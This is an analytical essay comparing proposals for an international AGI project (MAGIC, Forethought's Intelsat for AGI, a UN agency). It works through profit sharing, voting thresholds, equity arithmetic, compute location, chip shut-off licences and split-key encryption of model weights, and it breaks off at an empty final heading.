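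Supporters of a UN AGI agency have not yet settled what it would do. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* draws on a report for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly and proposes a feasibility study for the agency. It compares the fear of an AGI race with the shared fear of nuclear war that produced arms agreements. Such an agency might only set rules and inspect laboratories. To become a joint project, it would also have to build AGI, a much larger job for the UN, which the great powers have often kept weak.

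A UN project would be the least exclusive option because it would be open to every member state. But it would leave out Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips and isn't a UN member, unless its founders created a special status for it.

MacAskill accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than the coalition he proposes and more likely to include China, which could reduce the danger of a race or a war. He still prefers a coalition because he thinks the United States would never give up enough power to the UN, the Security Council could block decisions, and a worldwide project would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments. In Forethought's note on world government, he and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought a strong leader or the army could govern their country well, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely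 to join a multilateral AGI project.

The survey shows a real difference, but it asked people about governing their own countries, whereas governments would cast the votes in an international body. Nearly a third of people in the trusted countries also liked the idea, which is not very reassuring.

MacAskill and Hadshar's second argument concerns the range of moral views among those in control. If one dictator controlled AGI, replacing the dictator with a coalition that represented a hundred million people would increase the number represented by eight orders of magnitude. Going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people would add only about one more. They conclude that avoiding autocracy matters far more than including everyone. The conclusion is reasonable, but the arithmetic understates the second step. Counted in orders of magnitude, admitting the other nine-tenths of humanity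 matters no more than replacing one ruler with a committee of ten. People outside the coalition would also have no vote to protect their interests.

### What each group receives

An exclusive project takes something away from countries, so it has to offer them something in return. Researchers have suggested this kind of bargain since at least 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that could offer membership and access to safe technology to countries that agree to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that sharing the benefits could also appeal to leading states, because it would enlarge the market for their products.

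MAGIC's first benefits would be scientific. Hausenloy and colleagues compare its early, narrow systems to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and hope these systems might find treatments for cancer. Once MAGIC had checked that a discovery was safe to release, every member could have it, because sending it to one more country would cost almost nothing. Money is harder to share because one country's gain is another's loss. If MAGIC later produced general-purpose systems that automated much of the economy, Hausenloy and colleagues would want the profits distributed equitably, but they give no formula, so governments would have to sign the ban before they knew their share.

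Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI sorts countries into members, non-members in good standing, and those without good standing.

| What a country receives | Member | Non-member in good standing | Not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | In proportion to its investment, plus a part of the reserve | A part of the reserve | None |
| Models | May pay to use those the project releases, remotely | The same | None |
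| Trade in AI products | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newly valuable resources | A fair share | A fair share | None |
| Pledge to respect its sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advanced chips | May buy them | Not promised | None |
| Influence over decisions | Yes | Unclear | No |

The most important difference between members and law-abiding outsiders is access to advanced chips. MacAskill lists the right to buy H100 chips or better among the extra benefits of membership. If outsiders couldn't buy such chips, a country that obeyed every rule but couldn't afford to invest would be unable to run powerful models on its own computers. Its hospitals and ministries would depend on remote access that the project could switch off. In his summary of the plan, he says this access would be cheap, but the treaty text promises only that countries could buy it.

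It is also unclear whether non-members in good standing could vote. They would own equity, and equity comes with votes, but MacAskill says only members would get influence over decisions.

The sovereignty pledge is meant to reassure outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar fear that if other countries thought the project might become a world government, they might steal its model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack its data centres. The project would therefore promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and its members would promise not to use it to persecute people in their own countries. But the power that makes outsiders need these promises might also let the project break them. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Outsiders would have no court or army that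 could enforce the promises, so their best protection would be the founders' ability to restrain one another.

### The reserve, worked for two countries

Intelsat for AGI would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half in proportion to population. If all 193 UN members qualified, each would get about 0.026 per cent from the equal half. The population half would add about 0.0003 per cent for Malta, which has roughly half a million of the world's 8 billion people, and about 0.9 per cent for India, which has about 1.4 billion.

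| | Malta | India |
|---|---|---|
| Equal part (per cent of equity) | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Population part (per cent of equity) | 0.0003 | 0.875 |
| Total (per cent of equity) | 0.026 | 0.90 |
| Income if yearly profits were 1 trillion dollars | 262 million dollars | 9 billion dollars |
| Income per person | about 520 dollars | about 6 dollars |

Each person in Malta would receive about 80 times as much as each person in India. Half of the reserve is divided by population, which is meant to favour large countries, but the other half is divided equally among countries, which gives people in tiny ones far more each. Even if profits reached 10 trillion dollars a year, close to a tenth of today's world economy, India would receive only about 64 dollars per person.

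India's 0.90 per cent would also fall just short of the 1 per cent a country needs for a board seat, and no country could get a seat through the reserve alone. India's reserve shares probably wouldn't count anyway, since the threshold refers to investment and India would not have paid for them.

MacAskill doesn't say what would happen to the share of a country that lost its good standing. If the other countries divided it, they would gain from every exclusion. Removing China, for example, would raise India's total from 0.90 to about 1.09 per cent.

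The formula also suits the purpose of the payments badly, which is to make countries stop frontier training. Malta has no frontier developers, so it would be paid without giving anything up. China would have to close down or hand over the largest AI industry outside the United States, but would receive about the same reserve share as India. Payments based on what each country gave up would give countries a stronger reason to stop, but most of the money would go to those already ahead. The population formula is fairer to poor people, so the founders would have to choose between fairness and stopping frontier training, or pay for both.

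### Good standing and the trade penalty

To be in good standing, a non-member must verifiably not have tried to train a model above the compute threshold without permission, and must not have carried out cyber attacks or "other aggressive action" against member countries. Inspectors could check the first condition, though hidden chips would be hard to find. The second depends much more on judgement. Most large states spy on each other's computer networks, and members might call a naval exercise or a trade embargo aggressive if they wanted to punish the country responsible.

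The members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country met the conditions. The nine founders would own 67 per cent of the equity, just enough to decide the matter among themselves, and the accused country could not appeal to anyone outside the project.

Countries that failed would lose all AI-related trade. Today that would mean chips, software and cloud services. If AGI could do nearly all economically useful work, almost every product would involve it, and losing that trade would be close to a general embargo. The penalty would therefore be much harsher in ten years than on the day a country signed.

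The members would also want help from other countries. MacAskill suggests asking non-members to promise not to supply countries that are not in good standing, and names China and Russia as possible targets. An earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, makes such help compulsory. An international body would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This makes a boycott easier to sustain, because a country that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certification. It would also force countries that sell to both America and China, such as Brazil or Indonesia, to choose a side, and the penalty for choosing wrongly would grow as AI advances.

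### Inclusion against security

MacAskill lists as a drawback that information would be harder to secure in an international project than in a purely American one, because more people and governments would be involved. Choosing the Five Eyes countries as founders is a sensible response to that problem. He includes the other four founders for their chip industries, so he accepts some extra security risk in return for bargaining power and supplies.

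Keeping countries out is risky too. A government with no share in AGI has more reason to steal it, which is partly why MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit. Hausenloy and colleagues would similarly share MAGIC's discoveries widely but limit its research to a few. Because countries can receive the products without the secrets, inclusion and security conflict less than they first appear to.

However, a country that receives products but not secrets depends on decisions it can't check. Someone in Kenya who used a MAGIC medicine could judge whether it worked, but Kenya's government couldn't judge whether the system that designed it was under control. Inspectors from outside the inner group could help if they had access to safety tests but not to the weights or training methods. Neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI gives excluded countries the right to send such inspectors, which would weaken security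 far less than admitting their scientists to the research.

Some proposals favor small groups for reasons other than security. Scher and colleagues propose a ban with no laboratory, and therefore no new models to steal, but they would still begin with only the United States and China on the governing council. They think an agreement with fewer parties is quicker to adjust, and they would consider adding states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. MacAskill also expects a smaller group to agree faster. Both proposals would leave out most countries because those countries have little to bargain with, and better security technology would not change that.

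### The people without a seat

The nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI have a little under a tenth of the world's population and would own two-thirds of the project. MacAskill doesn't defend this as fair, but argues in his Forethought footnotes that it may still be the best feasible option if the United States is essential and would not accept less influence. He also compares it with the United States building AGI alone, in which case other countries would have even less control and might lose all their power.

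The reply works best as a defence of the American share. If the United States would refuse any share below 52 per cent, a fairer plan that it rejected would not help Indians or Nigerians. But nobody has tested that limit, and the United States eventually accepted a 40 per cent cap in the original Intelsat, after the system it wanted was already running.

The same reply doesn't explain how MacAskill divides the other 48 per cent. He gives 15 to the other founders and 10 to the reserve, and offers 23 for sale to whoever can pay. The project could double the reserve to 20 per cent by selling 13 instead of 23, without taking anything from the United States or the other founders. It would raise less money, and governments or companies hoping to invest would object. But the poorest countries would have twice the income from AGI, and if the reserved equity carried votes, they would also have some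 say in how the project used AGI.

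## How votes are shared and what they decide

Equity with votes would help poor countries only if their votes could change a result. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule for MAGIC, so it is unclear how its members would settle a dispute about whether a model was safe. MacAskill's voting rule for Intelsat for AGI is detailed enough to calculate who would win a vote. But his summary includes a condition that is missing from his draft treaty, and without that condition the United States might not need anyone else's consent even for the most important decisions.

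### Five ways to share votes

In a set of 266 international organisations from the decades after the Second World War, about 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent gave some members more votes than others. These figures come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough note. Much of the note's other information came from conversations with language models.

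The UN General Assembly and CERN's Council give each state one vote. Decisions come quickly under this rule, but many small states can outvote a few powerful ones, and the powerful states usually anticipate this. According to Forethought, powerful states made sure that the General Assembly's resolutions would not be binding. The United States wanted weighted votes in the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, and refused to join when it didn't get them.

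Allocating votes by population would treat people, rather than governments, equally. In a worldwide project, India and China would each have about 17 per cent of the votes and the United States about 4 per cent. Supporters can argue that the decisions would affect everyone and that nobody's interests should count for less because of their nationality. But governments would cast the votes, so people living under a dictatorship would have no more say than before. The American government would also be very unlikely to accept 4 per cent while American companies led the field.

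Allocating votes by investment gives the most control to the largest funders. The World Bank and the fusion project ITER work roughly like this, and Forethought lists the European share at ITER as 45.6 per cent, with 9.1 per cent for each of the other six members. Powerful states join such organisations more readily, but weaker members run a greater risk of exploitation and tend to comply less. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) gives a practical reason for giving large states more votes, since they may otherwise reduce their participation or work behind the scenes to undo the group's decisions. One of its examples is the Kassebaum Amendment of 1985, in which the US Congress held back part of the country's UN contribution to press for weighted votes on the budget.

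Investment shares can also stay the same after the facts that justified them have changed. Forethought says the United States now has too many votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and China and Europe have too few. Changing the shares takes 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States, with a little over 16 per cent, is the only country that can block a change alone.

Unanimity requires every member to vote in favour, while consensus requires only that nobody formally objects. Either gives each member a veto, so governments can join without much fear of exploitation, but decisions take longer. Forethought cites a survey of about a thousand delegates to some fifty organisations, who rated bodies that decided by consensus as worse at solving problems. Small organisations and security organisations are the most likely to require unanimity, and a nine-country AGI project would be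 both. MacAskill deliberately departs from this pattern. Forethought explains that he limits the other countries' influence to a few decisions so that the project is acceptable to the United States and doesn't get stuck in bureaucracy.

A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy therefore can't pass a law on their own, and neither can twenty small states. The Seabed Authority goes further, with separate groups for the largest consumers of seabed minerals, the largest investors in mining, the exporters and the developing countries. Important decisions need a majority in each group and two-thirds overall. Each added requirement protects some members but gives others another way to block a decision.

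The table compares the American share of the vote under three of these rules.

| Basis for the votes | US share among the nine founders (per cent) | US share in a worldwide project (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each state | 11 | 0.5 |
| Population | 45 | 4 |
| Equity in Intelsat for AGI | 78 | 52 |

If the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI voted by population, the United States would still have nearly half of the votes and would need one partner to win. That is a modest requirement compared with a worldwide vote, but under the share MacAskill proposes, the United States would need no partner.

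*Voting Rules in International Organizations*, by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, concludes that every major voting system is unsatisfactory because it is hard to make decisions efficiently and also protect each member's legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they want, so that three votes cost nine times as much as one. A member would spend heavily only on the questions it cared about most. They admit the idea may be too unusual to adopt. It also suits an AGI project badly, because a country that had grown rich from AGI could afford to buy many votes on every question.

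### Fixing the votes before AGI arrives

Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) gives a further reason not to allocate votes by population. MacAskill and Hadshar expect very fast population growth to become possible after AGI, either because digital minds count as citizens or because artificial wombs and robot carers let a country raise children in large numbers. If votes followed population, the fastest-growing country could take control of the project, and every member would have a reason to try to outgrow the others. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore fix each country's share in advance.

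They also reject one state, one vote, because it would give around a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. The number is nearer 60 among UN members, since only countries with fewer than about 3.4 million people would have that much, but the objection still holds. So they want votes to be weighted and fixed.

The argument about artificial wombs supports fixed votes, but not votes by investment. The founders could allocate votes by each country's 2026 population and never update them. No country could then gain votes by increasing its population, and people would still have started out equal. The obstacle is getting American consent, which is a fair practical concern but a separate one.

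MacAskill and Hadshar accept that fixed voting shares could become very unfair, since a country with 1 per cent of the votes might one day hold a fifth of the world's people. They give this as another reason to make the first arrangement temporary. But if governments expected the renegotiated shares to follow population, they would again have a reason to increase their populations beforehand.

A reader named Ebenezer Dukakis objected that the same worry applies inside a democracy, where the fastest-growing faction could win the national election and so control the country's votes in the project. Fixing each country's share of the votes doesn't prevent this. If a party in the United States could create millions of loyal digital voters, it would gain 52 per cent of the votes in Intelsat for AGI by winning the national election. National laws on who counts as a voter could prevent it, so the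 safety of the project would depend partly on American election law, which the other members couldn't change.

### What needs two-thirds in Intelsat for AGI

Votes in Intelsat for AGI are proportional to equity. The United States gets 52 per cent, the other eight founders together get 15, the reserve gets 10, and 23 are for sale. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself.

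Forethought's draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision that need two-thirds of the vote. It doesn't specify what happens when a vote falls short, so the right-hand column gives the most likely result based on the treaty's wording.

| Major decision | If neither side reaches two-thirds |
|---|---|
| Which company develops AGI | The project has no developer and cannot start |
| Constraints on the model specification | Unclear; perhaps the company uses its own |
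| When to deploy a model | The model stays inside the project |
| Whether to pass intellectual property to private companies | The project keeps it |
| When to release a model's weights | The weights stay secret |
| Whether to refuse a willing applicant | The applicant joins |
| Whether a non-member is in good standing | Unclear; it depends on how members put the question |
| Amendments to the treaty | The old terms continue |
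| Enforcement of the project's agreements | The offender goes unpunished |

The United States can block all nine because the others hold at most 48 per cent of the votes between them. Enforcement is one of the nine, so the United States could block any punishment for breaking its agreements. MacAskill's rule gives this veto to the United States alone, whereas the Baruch Plan would have removed it for every country, including the United States.

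Applicants are admitted unless two-thirds vote to keep them out, so the United States might be unable to exclude China if its partners wanted China to join.

The draft also requires two-thirds to agree on a responsible scaling policy, which is not on the list. This is a document that commits a developer to particular safeguards as its models become more capable. Everything else is an ordinary decision, including the budget, the size and timing of training runs, the price of access and, unless the scaling policy covers it, whether to pause. Under MacAskill's rule, the partners could block the deployment of a finished model but couldn't make the project stop training the next one, even though he wants a monopoly partly so that it can slow down.

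### Two-thirds of what?

Whether the United States needs its partners for a major decision depends on which equity counts towards the total. MacAskill doesn't settle this. The footnote to the American share in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* doesn't mention unsold shares or companies' shares. He also doesn't say whether the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. The figures below are calculated from his percentages and don't appear in his proposal.

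| Equity that counts towards the total | Total | Two-thirds of it | Votes the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, sold or unsold | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| Founders and the reserve | 77 | 51.3 | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 44.7 | None |
| Founders, the reserve and 10 points that countries have bought | 87 | 58.0 | 6.0 |

If all equity counts and nobody outside the founding group can vote yet, the nine founders together have 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than they need for a major decision. If the eight partners had equal shares of just under 2 per cent each, any one of them could block such a decision. New Zealand might be an exception, because it would get only about 0.2 per cent if the eight divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, and the others could then pass the decision without it.

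If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their equity dropped out of the count because they can't vote, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. It could then make every major decision alone, including choosing the company, setting the constraints on the specification and amending the treaty. The same would be true on the first day, before any sale, if unsold equity didn't count.

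If the reserve is voted, the United States loses its two-thirds of the votes as soon as other countries buy more than 1 per cent of the equity; if it is not, they would have to buy more than 11 per cent. The partner countries would therefore have good reason to buy early, and the United States to prefer companies as investors.

MacAskill probably means votes to be counted as a share of all the equity, since he writes in his summary that the United States "gets 52% of votes", which is true only on that basis. But companies can't vote, so any shares they bought would then count towards the total but never in favour, making a two-thirds majority harder to reach. A treaty would have to state the rule exactly. The original Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a set number of votes from members other than the largest.

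Selling shares to countries would also weaken the partners, even if all shares counted in votes. Once countries had bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would still need another 14.7 percentage points, but it could get them from anyone. A single rich buyer with 15 per cent, such as Saudi Arabia, could supply them without any of the eight partners.

### The condition missing from the treaty

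In MacAskill's summary, major decisions need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes, which guards against all of this. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five of its eight partners however the equity was counted, and any four partners could block it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, as could the four countries chosen for their chip industries.

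The draft treaty, which is supposed to spell out the same proposal in more detail, leaves this condition out. This looks like an oversight, since MacAskill says he wants to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence. But negotiators work from treaty text, and the missing condition is the one that would matter most to eight of the nine signatories.

In a simple model, MacAskill and Hadshar suppose that a democracy has a 20 per cent chance at any time of having a leader with authoritarian ambitions, and that several such leaders would have to act together to make the project autocratic. If it takes four, the chance of that happening is 0.16 per cent. Applied to the voting rule, the model gives a 20 per cent chance if the United States can act alone, and about 0.2 per cent if it needs the support of any five of its eight partners.

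The real reduction would be smaller, because the model wrongly assumes that the countries' politics are independent. Authoritarian movements often rise in several democracies at once, and an American president could pressure allies that depend on American troops. The 20 per cent also applies in full to any harm that a leader could do through ordinary decisions, which never need a partner's vote.

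The condition protects only the founders. Countries that joined later could supply money and votes but couldn't help block a decision on the second count. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a similar problem in a proposal for AI chips that would accept new rules only with the approval of several states. Unless a major state has enough votes to block new rules by itself, others could together pass rules that harm it, such as one slowing down the kind of chip or model it mostly uses. According to the paper, major states would therefore probably insist on an effective veto.

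China could not get a blocking share in Intelsat for AGI. Even if it bought all the equity for sale and its part of the reserve carried votes, it would have about 24 per cent of the vote, and blocking a decision takes more than a third. It would be paying for a project whose decisions its main rival could block but it could not. The paper also points out that states might accept the risk of being outvoted if they were unsure who would be on the losing side, since the same rule would protect them from other states. China would have little doubt that it would be on the losing side.

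Weaker states sometimes accept being outvoted if they can leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decided by weighted or majority voting than where they decided unanimously. They interpret a free right to leave as insurance against bad decisions later. MacAskill's draft has no clause on leaving, and a right to leave would protect members less here than in most organisations, because a country that left would still have to give up frontier training to stay in good standing and would lose its right to buy advanced chips.

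### Who writes the AI's specification

The decision on the model specification could have the longest-lasting effect of the nine major decisions. A model specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave and whom it should obey. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that, if developers can make AGI follow such a document, the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say over it, including what to do when it is unclear and when to change it. The board would then control both the first AGI and the systems that AGI helped to build.

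The draft treaty would require a two-thirds vote only on the constraints that the specification must respect, such as that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. The rest of the specification would be decided by ordinary vote or written by the contracted company.

The constraints might forbid the system to help one country harm another. If American officials then asked it to disable the air defences of a state they believed was about to attack Japan, someone would have to decide whether this was harm or self-defence. If that counts as interpreting the constraints, and interpretation is an ordinary decision, the United States could decide alone. Germany and Canada would have voted for the constraint without controlling how it was interpreted.

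The constraint against loyalty to one country would not by itself stop the United States from controlling an AGI that obeyed the board, even if the AGI were instructed to treat every member impartially, because the United States always has a majority on ordinary questions. To prevent this, the treaty would have to name the kinds of order that the AI should refuse without two-thirds approval, or give disputes about the constraint's meaning to a body in which the United States had no majority.

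Changing the constraints also takes a two-thirds vote, so those adopted at the start stay until a large majority wants something else. The United States can block any change. This favours the partners if the early text is good, because no later American government could weaken it alone, provided that the founders' condition applied or the count ran to 100. The partners would do best to settle the constraints in the founding treaty, while the project still needs their chips and money.

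### When nobody has enough votes

Raising every voting threshold would protect the partners better but make the project less able to act. On the UN Security Council, the great powers insisted on vetoes, and the smaller countries insisted on requiring nine votes out of fifteen so that the great powers would need some of their votes too. Each demand was reasonable, but together, according to Forethought, they made gridlock the default.

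In Intelsat for AGI, vetoes could hold up decisions, starting with the first major one, the choice of company. If all equity carries votes and each partner has a veto, the Dutch or South Korean government could refuse consent until it got a better share of the data centres or the profits. The other seven partners could do the same. Meanwhile, companies outside the project might keep training models, because the ban would have little force until the project began work.

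A deadlock over deployment is less alarming because the model stays undeployed. That is the right result if some members think the model is dangerous. It does harm if one bloc is withholding its votes to win an unrelated argument when the model could find weaknesses in hospital computers before criminals do, or design a vaccine during an epidemic.

The draft mentions only the decision to deploy a model, so it is unclear how members would vote to withdraw one. If the deployment rule also covers withdrawal, a third of the votes could keep a faulty model in use. If withdrawal counts as an ordinary matter, the United States alone could keep it in use. A sensible rule would make it easier to withdraw a model than to deploy one. For example, approval could lapse after a few months unless two-thirds renewed it, or any three founders could suspend a model while inspectors examined it. Partners could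 misuse the power to suspend, but a short time limit would restrict the damage.

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China vetoes, which suit a body that only sets limits. A project that trains models has to decide every week what to do next, and it would probably achieve very little if two rival governments could veto each decision.

The original Intelsat could break deadlocks on some decisions because the voting threshold dropped after 60 days. A similar rule could work for an AGI project's contracts and budgets, but it would be dangerous for deployment or the specification, because the United States could wait for the lower threshold. During an intelligence explosion, the question might also be out of date after 60 days.

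The United States could also leave the project and start a new one. Forethought describes how the largest trading powers did this when they created the World Trade Organization in 1995. Some members of the earlier trade agreement, GATT, disliked the new obligations, so the largest powers withdrew from it and signed a new treaty. The other members had to accept the new terms or lose the benefits of trading with those powers under the old ones. An American government that lost patience with its partners could offer them a similar choice, which limits how much any voting rule can restrain it. The partners' votes would be most useful while the United States still needed something it would lose by leaving.

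## Who builds the system and who holds the computers, weights and results

If the United States held the building, the computers and the weights, American officials could deploy a model even after partners in Intelsat for AGI, such as Japan or Germany, had won a vote against it. The partners would have no way to enforce the treaty. The proposals therefore also cover who employs the scientists, where the computers are, and what someone would need to run the model.

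### One site, several laboratories or a contractor

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC work at a single guarded site, with scientists it selects itself. They want the site in a neutral country and suggest somewhere like Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. Neither superpower could send its police into the building, but Singapore could, and it would also control the roads, visas and power supply. The treaty would therefore have to limit Singapore's authority over the site, but the proposal doesn't discuss this. The electricity would also be hard for a small island to supply, since a cluster of a million H100 chips would use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

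Building the system at a single site would let attackers concentrate on one place, and it would put all the safety research under one management. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this could slow the work, because a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. One laboratory could then catch another's mistakes, but the project would have up to nine sites to guard. If each had a copy of the best model, a thief would need to get into only one.

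In Forethought's plan, MacAskill proposes that Intelsat for AGI hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, instead of setting up a new laboratory. Intelsat for AGI would pay for the training runs and own the resulting models. Hiring existing companies would probably save years, because they already have the teams and the software.

However, although the project would legally own the weights, the company's employees would hold them. All three companies are American or American-owned. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US government compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, though how far it could use the Act to take control of AI development is disputed. If Washington gave the contractor orders that contradicted the project's, the employees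 would have to choose between American law and a contract with an international body. MAGIC's scientists wouldn't have an American employer, but many would have American passports and families in the United States, so they would face some of the same pressure.

### Half the computers abroad

MacAskill would put half of the project's computing in the United States and half in other founding countries. He thinks that the American half would make the plan more attractive to the US government, and that electricity is cheaper there and its supply easier to expand.

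An equal split would be hard to achieve at the scale of frontier AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 per cent, China's at 15, the European Union's at 5 and everyone else's at 5. These shares are based on who controls the chips, which is only a rough guide to where the chips are. But even if every country except the United States and China gave the project all its computing, the foreign half would be only 10 per cent of the world's total. If the United States matched it, another 65 per cent of the total would remain in American hands outside the project. The partners would have to build an enormous amount of new data centre capacity, or American companies would have to build it abroad.

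Dividing the computers also doesn't divide the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts rules for protecting models against the world's most capable intelligence services. The rules would keep every system that handles the weights inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network within a single facility. Connections out of the enclave would be too slow to send the weights through, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, though they speculate that sites could exchange updates by disk once a day.

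Under rules like these, the model would be trained at either an American site or a Dutch one, and the host country would hold all of it. If the United States broke away, partners with half the computers could carry on alone, but they would not have the best model if it had been trained in the United States. They could ask for the final training runs to take place elsewhere. The United States would then have to rely on a promise from its partners, and it is hard to imagine a president agreeing to that.

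### Shut-off switches

MacAskill also wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to switches that shut down the data centres, in case the United States took them over after they had produced AGI. In a Forethought footnote, he concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept this. He offers a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. But under this version the partners could destroy only their own half of the chips, and the American half would easily be enough to run a finished model.

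A remote switch is difficult to build because whoever has the machine controls the messages that reach it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that an owner could block any signal telling a chip to stop. The only reliable method is to make the chip stop by itself unless it keeps receiving permission. Suppose the project's chips needed a new licence every Monday, signed by all nine founders. If American soldiers occupied a data centre on a Tuesday, Canada could refuse to sign the next licence, and the chips would stop six days later. A daily licence would stop them sooner, but then a cyber attack on one ministry could halt the whole project.

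MacAskill doesn't say whether one founder could stop the project alone. If every signature were necessary, New Zealand could stop a project in which it might have 0.2 per cent of the votes. If six signatures were enough, it would take four founders to stop it, the same number that could block a major decision under the condition in his summary. Letting any founder stop the project gives the best protection against a seizure, but it also lets any founder demand concessions from the others by threatening to do so.

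Present chips don't have such switches. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each of which checks for permission and blocks an essential operation without it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes multiparty control, in which chips begin a frontier training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. But in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed enforcement inside the chip as largely theoretical. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the old ones takes longer still. Makers could instead put the licence check in firmware, the software built into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that this would be quicker to develop but less robust.

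The emergency drills that Miotti proposes could show how long the switches take to work. But the switches stop only the chips that have them. A member that seized a data centre could copy the weights before the licence ran out and run them on ordinary chips, which the United States would have in large numbers.

### Splitting the key

MacAskill proposes, "if technically feasible", to encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that they could be decrypted only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a method published in 1979. Since the weights of a large model take up about a terabyte, the practical way would be to encrypt them with a short secret key and split the key among the founders.

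The method relies on the fact that many straight lines pass through any one point, but only one passes through any two. Suppose the key is 7. The project picks the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one person can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

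A more complicated curve needs more points. If six of the nine founders were needed to unlock the model, the equation would be y = k + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴ + ex⁵, where k is the key and the project picks a through e at random. Six points determine the curve, but five leave every possible key equally likely, so the United States would learn nothing about the key even if four partners gave it their shares. Any four founders can therefore keep the model locked by withholding their shares.

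| Founders needed to unlock | Smallest group that can refuse | Shares the founders can lose and still recover the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring more shares to read the weights makes theft harder but increases the risk of losing the model. If all nine shares were needed, a fire in one embassy could make the weights permanently unreadable.

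The United States might object to letting any six of the nine members unlock the model, because its partners could then do so without it, although they could never win a vote without it. The project could solve this by splitting the key into two pieces that are useless separately. The United States would hold one piece, and any five of the eight partners could rebuild the other. Unlocking the model would then take the United States and five partners, and any four partners could still block it. The founders would also have to create the key jointly, with each contributing a random part, or whoever created it could keep a copy.

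MacAskill's draft treaty covers only where the computers go and who owns the models. It includes neither the switches nor the split key, so the partners would have to notice that these were missing and insist on them, as with the founders' vote.

### Once the model is running

A split key protects a model only in storage. To use the model, six founders have to combine their shares, which leaves the weights on the computers in usable form. An AGI that worked around the clock would therefore almost never be locked. A model in training changes constantly, so the founders couldn't lock it until the run finished, and a host could seize it before then. The split key would work best for backups, retired models and models waiting for a vote on deployment.

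Newer chips can partly protect a model while it is running. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips, paired with a suitable server processor, can hide the weights from the software that runs the data centre. The system encrypts the links between chips and can send a remote party a report proving how it is set up. The founders could use these reports to release their shares only to approved machines.

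Whoever controls the building can do things that software can't prevent. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extracted secrets from protected processors through a device fitted between a server's memory and its sockets. Preventing such attacks requires new hardware. *TEE Anchor* describes closely guarded data centres as safer because outsiders can't reach the machines, but guards wouldn't help if they worked for the government seizing the site. Thiergart and colleagues also note that chip makers don't intend their products to withstand physical attacks.

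Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people to approve every critical operation on the most dangerous models. A joint project could require the two to come from different countries, so a secret theft would need accomplices from both. This wouldn't stop an army from seizing the models, but the partners would know at once and could refuse to sign the next licence.

### An international holder of computing

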